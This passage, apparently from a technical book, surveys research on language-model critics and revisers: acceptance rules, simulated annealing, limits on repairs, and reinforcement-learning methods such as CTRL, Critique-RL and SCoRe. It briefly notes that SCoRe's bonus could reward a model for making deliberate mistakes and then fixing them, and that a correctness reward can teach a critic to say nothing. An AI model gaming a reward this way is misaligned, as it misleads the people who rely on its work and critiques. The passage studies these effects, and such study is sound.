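If checks run right after each revision, a system can discard a revision that breaks something and go back to the previous version. Researchers can also use the check results as a reward to train critics and revisers that break less.

### Keeping a revision or restoring the previous version

An acceptance rule decides whether a revision replaces the version before it. A strict rule works like this:

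```
current = draft
old_checks = every check that the draft passes

repeat up to N times:
    critique = critic(current)
    if the critique reports no flaw: stop
    new_checks = checks for the flaw in the critique
    candidate = reviser(current, critique)
    if candidate passes all old_checks and all new_checks:
        current = candidate
        add new_checks to old_checks
    otherwise:
        keep current

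return current
```

Adding the new checks to the old ones stops a later round from undoing a repair. After a rejection, the reviser needs new information, such as which check failed, or it may produce the same candidate again. If the checks are reliable, the final version passes every check the draft passed, but the rule doesn't protect anything the checks don't cover.

The strict rule also discards useful fixes. In the previous section's example, critic A's critiques led to 80 fixes, 24 of which broke an older test. The rule would restore the drafts of those 24 programs, which would undo the new breakage but bring back the original flaws. If a flaw lets strangers read customer records and the broken test only checks a date format, restoring the draft is the worse choice. The veto in Dechtiar and colleagues' contract system similarly threw away good repairs along with bad ones.

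Some good fixes have to break something temporarily. For example, if a fix requires a pricing function to take the currency as an extra input, every existing call to the function fails until the reviser updates that call. A rule applied after each small step would always reject the first one. One solution is to let the reviser finish the whole change on a separate copy and run the checks only at the end.

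### Sometimes accepting a worse version

Another approach is to relax the rule. Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023), in *LLMRefine*, compared three rules on translations, long answers and summaries. A feedback model listed the location, type and severity of each error, and PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, rewrote the text. For translations, a major error cost 5 points and a minor error 1. The rules were:

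- always accept the new version;
- accept it only if its score is higher;
- use simulated annealing, which accepts any version that scores at least as well and sometimes accepts a worse one.

Simulated annealing accepts a new version with probability

min(1, e^((*s*_new − *s*_old)/(*nT*)))

where *s* is the score, *n* is a constant (4 in the experiments) and *T* is a "temperature" that starts at 0.8 and falls by 10% each round. In the first round, a translation with one extra minor error has a 73% chance of acceptance, and one with an extra major error has a 21% chance. By the tenth round, these chances have fallen to 45% and 2%. The search can therefore wander early on and becomes stricter later.

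The table shows average quality after five rounds for texts in which the feedback model had found an error. The translation scores come from an automatic quality measure, and the others are based on word overlap with a reference text.

| Task | Draft | Always accept | Accept only improvements | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, 2022 | 67.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 70.1 |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
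| English to German, 2022 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| English to German, 2023 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.4 |
| Long answers | 18.3 | 25.4 | 25.7 | 26.4 |
| Summaries | 26.1 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Accepting only improvements was no better overall than accepting everything. Simulated annealing scored highest on all six sets, by 0.2 to 0.9 points. Bilingual professionals comparing English-to-German translations preferred annealing in 31% of cases and the improvements-only rule in 22%, and had no preference in 47%. These results are averages or comparisons between rules, so they don't show how many texts each rule repaired or damaged.

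One example shows how the improvements-only rule gets stuck. PaLM 2 translated a Chinese complaint about a slow restaurant as "A meal had been waiting for an hour and a half." The next four rewrites had the same feedback score as this draft, so the improvements-only rule kept the draft. Annealing accepted them and reached "A meal took an hour and a half to arrive." Since annealing never had to accept a lower-scoring version here, a rule that rejects only lower scores might have done as well.

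The feedback model also detects errors poorly. On Chinese-to-English news, human annotators had marked only 30% of the characters it marked as errors, and it found only 31% of the characters they marked. A version with a higher score may therefore be worse, whichever rule accepts it.

### Restricting the repair and reviewing it again

A system can also limit what a repair can change. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CAM-Bench* when they turned 778 textbook exercises into 1,000 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A theorem can be valid Lean and still misstate the exercise. For example, if an exercise concerns all square matrices and a repair adds the assumption that the matrix is symmetric, Lean still accepts the statement, but the problem has become easier.

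A model first rewrites each exercise so that it makes sense without the rest of the textbook. A reviewer compares the result with the original and accepts it, sends it for repair or sets it aside. The repair may address only the defects the reviewer named. It may tidy the notation, copy in a definition the system has already found in the book, or restore an assumption that the source supports. It may not invent a missing definition, add an unsupported assumption, or make the claim weaker or stronger. Every repaired exercise goes through a second review.

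The system translates each exercise into Lean one block at a time, and accepted blocks are read-only. Once a new block compiles, a model checks whether it keeps the intended meaning, and any correction goes back to the compiler. Each new attempt also receives a short history of failed patches and why they were rejected, which makes the system less likely to alternate between two bad versions.

These safeguards differ in strength. Making accepted blocks read-only rules out damage to them, but it also prevents later steps from correcting any mistakes they contain. The ban on changing the meaning works only when the reviewer notices the change, and Long and colleagues don't treat the model reviewer's verdicts as the only test of correctness. Every repair is compared with the original exercise because a reviewer who saw only the previous version might approve a series of small changes in meaning.

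### How many rounds are worthwhile

Early rounds of revision tend to fix the easy errors. Later rounds have fewer errors left to fix and more correct work to damage, so even a low damage rate can outweigh the repairs.

Extra rounds can still be worthwhile when tests are used to judge whether the work is finished. An extra round helped Cuadron and Gupta's coding agents finish more work, but it also caused more breakage.

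Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, show how text can drift from the original when revision continues until the target score stops rising. Their model edits online arguments that are insulting, overemotional or unclear. They fed each result back to the model until the share that a classifier rated as appropriate stopped rising, which took 11 rounds. That share rose by 24 percentage points, but the arguments' similarity to the originals fell from 0.742 to about 0.5, and the share of edits that kept the text fluent fell by 30 points.

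Individual edits stayed almost as close to the sentences they changed as in the first round. The drift accumulated over successive edits, so a rule that compares each version only with the previous one would have missed most of the loss.

Human raters still ranked the 11-round version first for overall quality in 82% of comparisons and the one-round version first in 9%. But the raters hadn't written the arguments, so their preference is weak evidence that the revisions preserved the authors' meaning.

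A sensible limit on the number of revision rounds depends on how much the checks cover. With a strict acceptance rule, extra rounds can't lower the results of reliable checks, but unchecked losses can still build up. If each accepted revision had an independent 2% chance of losing something unchecked, ten revisions would have an 18% chance of causing at least one such loss. At least one check should therefore compare the latest version with the original draft.

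### Rewarding a critic for the revision that follows

An acceptance rule can reject a bad revision only after the reviser has produced it. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make bad revisions rarer by training the critic. Their method, CTRL, trains it on programming problems with tests. The critic starts as a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the model that writes and revises the programs, and only the critic changes during training.

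1. Qwen2.5-Coder writes a program, and the researchers run the tests.
2. The critic receives a hint based on the result. The hint asks for brief praise if the program passes, suggests starting again if it fails completely, and gives the error message and test case if it fails in part.
3. The critic learns to write the critiques that these hints produced, but without seeing the hints.
4. In the next stage, the critic writes a group of different critiques of the same program.
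5. Qwen2.5-Coder revises the program once for each critique.
6. A critique earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test, and 0 if it doesn't.
7. Training makes critiques with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The last step scores each critique by its "advantage":

*A* = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the critic writes four critiques of a correct program, and one of them leads the reviser to break it. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The harmful critique has an advantage of −1.73, and the others each have +0.58. Training therefore discourages breakage even though the reward has no separate penalty for it. If all four revisions pass, or all four fail, every advantage is 0 and the critic learns nothing from that program.

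After training, the critic works without test results. The next table compares it with two critics that had no such training, with Qwen2.5-Coder as the reviser. CodeContests contains hard competition problems, and MBPP+ contains basic ones. Figures are percentages of all problems.

| Critic | Rounds | CodeContests: repaired | Broken | Passed | MBPP+: repaired | Broken | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
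| None | 0 | – | – | 7.88 | – | – | 77.83 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 | 3.49 | 3.49 | 77.83 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4.85 | 2.06 | 10.67 | 3.81 | 4.18 | 77.46 |
| CTRL | 1 | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 | 2.43 | 1.43 | 78.84 |
| CTRL | 3 | 8.12 | 0.85 | 15.15 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5 | 3.76 | 2.42 | 9.21 | 3.81 | 5.61 | 76.03 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7.03 | 2.42 | 12.48 | 4.34 | 7.57 | 74.60 |
| CTRL | 5 | 9.21 | 0.85 | 16.24 | 3.23 | 2.38 | 78.68 |

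After three rounds of revision with CTRL as the critic, the pass rate on CodeContests rose from 7.88% to 15.15%. The reviser broke 0.85% of all the programs, but only 7.88% were correct to begin with, so it broke about 11% of the correct ones. With either of the other critics, that share was 31% after five rounds.

MBPP+ is a better test of damage because most of its drafts were correct. There, CTRL led to fewer repairs than the other critics and came out ahead only because it led to much less breakage. With GPT-4o as critic, going from one round to five repaired another 0.53% of programs but broke another 3.39%.

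The reinforcement stage (steps 4 to 7) accounts for most of the improvement. On CodeContests, the critic that had completed only the first three steps led to repairs in 3.52% of problems and breakages in 3.03%. An untrained critic that could see the test results did as well as CTRL after one round, leading to repairs in 3.88% of problems and no breakages. So when tests are available, running them may be simpler than training a critic.

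The benefit carried over only partly to a different reviser. When GPT-4o wrote and revised the programs, it repaired 4.97% of them and broke 2.55% on CodeContests after one round with CTRL. On LiveCodeBench, it repaired 2.14% and broke 1.07% with CTRL, compared with 3.93% and 0.89% with untrained Qwen2.5-Coder as the critic.

### Rewarding correct verdicts as well

CTRL gives the critic full reward even when it wrongly objects to a correct program, as long as the reviser ignores the objection and the program still passes. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also rewards the critic for judging the draft correctly.

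The researchers first trained critics on school maths problems, rewarding only the correctness of answers. When the reward was 1 for a correct final answer, the critics became too cautious. The reviser broke fewer correct answers, but its repairs hardly improved. The researchers then tried a reward of 1 for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one. Repairs increased, but breakages didn't fall much.

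A simplified case shows why. Suppose the critic thinks a draft has probability *p* of being wrong. If the critic objects, the reviser repairs half of the wrong drafts and breaks all the correct ones. If the critic approves, the draft stays the same.

| Reward | Average reward for approving | Average reward for objecting | Objecting pays when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any correct final answer | 1 − *p* | 0.5*p* | *p* is above 67% |
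| 1 for a repair, 0.2 for keeping a right answer | 0.2(1 − *p*) | 0.5*p* | *p* is above 29% |

The reward thus changes the critic's threshold for calling a draft wrong, but doesn't directly train it to tell which drafts are wrong. Xi and colleagues found that critics trained with these rewards got better at recognising one kind of draft, correct or incorrect, but worse at recognising the other.

Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. The first stage rewards the critic only for a correct verdict on the draft. The second rewards it for a correct final answer and, to a lesser extent, for a correct verdict, and penalises it for moving too far from the first-stage model.

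A 7-billion-parameter model answered 45.7% of the competition problems in MATH correctly without a critic, 53.9% with a critic trained by CTRL's method and 58.4% with one trained by Critique-RL. CTRL's critic gave correct verdicts 71.4% of the time, and Critique-RL's did so 85.2% of the time. Critique-RL raised the repair rate and lowered the damage rate during training, but the paper plots these rates only as curves. Its tables give the net change, so the two rates can't be compared exactly with CTRL's repairs and breakages.

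Better verdicts don't always lead to much better answers. On TheoremQA, which includes questions from physics and finance, Critique-RL's verdicts were right 51.1% of the time, against 24.4% for a critic trained only on example critiques. When a strong reasoning model did the revising, final accuracy was 30.4% with Critique-RL and 29.8% with the other critic.

### Training a reviser to change only wrong answers

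A reviser can also learn when to leave an answer alone. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve a maths problem and then reconsider its answer. They gave the model no critique and told it only that the solution might contain an error. The table compares their method, SCoRe, with training on examples, and again gives percentages of all problems.

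| Training | First answer correct | Repaired | Broken | Second answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 41.4 |
| The model's own successful repairs | 55.4 | 5.4 | 19.6 | 41.2 |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 53.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 54.0 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 54.2 |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 55.0 |
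| SCoRe | 60.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 64.4 |

A model trained only on successful repairs learned to change answers whether or not they were wrong. Adding examples of correct answers that stayed correct reduced the damage. One model trained this way had a damage rate of zero, but it was useless as a reviser because it also stopped fixing wrong answers.

Ordinary reinforcement learning led to a similar problem. The model learned to give the best first answer it could and then leave it alone. SCoRe counters this in two stages. It first trains the second answer while keeping the first close to what the untrained model would write, so that there are still errors to correct. It then rewards both answers and adds a bonus:

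bonus = α × (second answer's reward − first answer's reward)

Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, the model scores a total of 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for keeping a right one, 0 for giving two wrong answers and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

Under these totals, a wrong first answer followed by a repair scores higher than two right answers, so a model could in principle gain by making deliberate mistakes and then fixing them. There is little sign that this happened. First-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% on the maths problems, and in a separate experiment on the programming test HumanEval it fell only from 53.7% to 52.4%. After SCoRe training, the model repaired 15.2% of the HumanEval programs and broke 3.0%, compared with 7.9% and 4.9% before.

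The programming results also show that testing a reviser only on broken work can hide the damage it does to correct work. A model trained on pairs of wrong and right programs fixed 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. When it revised its own drafts, some of which were correct, it repaired 4.3% and broke 6.1%.

### Training for small or separate edits

A reward can also favour repairs that change less of the draft. Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to make minimal code fixes. Training on examples taught the model to handle only the kinds of bug it had seen. The model trained with reinforcement learning fixed 78.2% of functions with unfamiliar kinds of bug, and its edits exceeded the minimal fix by an average of only 0.050 on their distance measure. Its general coding ability didn't fall.

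Their benchmark contains only broken functions, so that repair rate can't be compared with a damage rate. Zhan and colleagues penalised edited lines and found that small edits alone don't guarantee a low damage rate.

Ziegenbein and colleagues trained their model to suggest separate edits, each pairing a passage with its replacement, instead of rewriting the whole argument. A reader can then keep a useful repair while rejecting a bad change elsewhere. During training, three classifiers check each edit separately for whether the sentence keeps a similar meaning, whether it stays fluent, and whether the pattern of added and deleted words resembles human editing. One reward depends on the share of edits that pass all three checks, and another on how appropriate the argument is after those edits are applied.

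The next table shows results for 225 arguments after one round of editing. All of them were inappropriate at the start, so the last column can be read as a repair rate, and the drop in similarity roughly indicates what was lost.

| Training | Edits that passed all three checks | Similarity to the original argument | Arguments made appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 0.707 | 40.4% |
| Reward for appropriateness only | 31.6% | 0.326 | 89.8% |
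| Full reward | 66.9% | 0.742 | 42.2% |

The model with the full reward made fewer than half as many arguments appropriate as the model rewarded for appropriateness alone, but it kept far more of the original. When the system applied only the edits that passed all three checks, the model with the full reward made 36.4% of arguments appropriate, compared with 32.4% for the other model.

Checking edits one at a time can miss conflicts between them. Suppose one edit corrects a figure and another corrects a conclusion that depends on it. Each reads well on its own, but accepting only one of them creates a contradiction. The meaning check is also lenient, because the researchers set its threshold to let through about 99% of human edits. An edit that reverses a claim but keeps most of the words might pass.

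### What the reward leaves out

Ziegenbein and colleagues also removed each check from the reward in turn, which shows directly what happens to a quality that training ignores. The figures are the shares of edits that passed the relevant check.

| Check | Before training | Full reward | Reward without this check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning | 82.3% | 91.5% | 70.0% |
| Fluency | 65.9% | 75.7% | 34.8% |
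| Human-like edit pattern | 93.1% | 93.9% | 89.3% |

Each quality improved when the reward included it and fell below its starting level when the reward left it out. Fluency fell the most, even though the model was still rewarded for similar meaning and human-like edits.

CTRL's critic may have had similar side effects. Revisions that followed its critiques kept less of the original code than revisions after self-critique (average similarity 0.313 versus 0.482). On LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of the final programs timed out, compared with 10.54% of the drafts. More programs passed overall, which was the purpose of the reward. But a failing program gets a reward of 0 whether it gives one wrong answer or never finishes, and whether it still does most of what the draft did or almost nothing. The reward therefore can't discourage damage to a program that would have failed anyway.

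Rewards based on final correctness can also teach a critic to say little. Suppose 95% of drafts are correct, and a critic's comments lead the reviser to repair 20% of the wrong ones and break 2% of the correct ones. The repairs add 1 percentage point to accuracy and the breakages remove 1.9, so a critic that approved every draft would receive a higher reward. Silence may be the right policy for a system that revises its work automatically, but it would be a serious loss for a person who wants to know what is wrong with a draft, because that person could have rejected the harmful changes and kept the repairs.

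A critic that almost never objects would look ideal if judged only by its damage rate, as Llama-3.1-8B would in Tanveer's experiment, where it accepted almost everything. Evaluators can detect this problem by testing critics on a mixture of correct and flawed drafts and reporting how often they object, along with their repair and damage rates.
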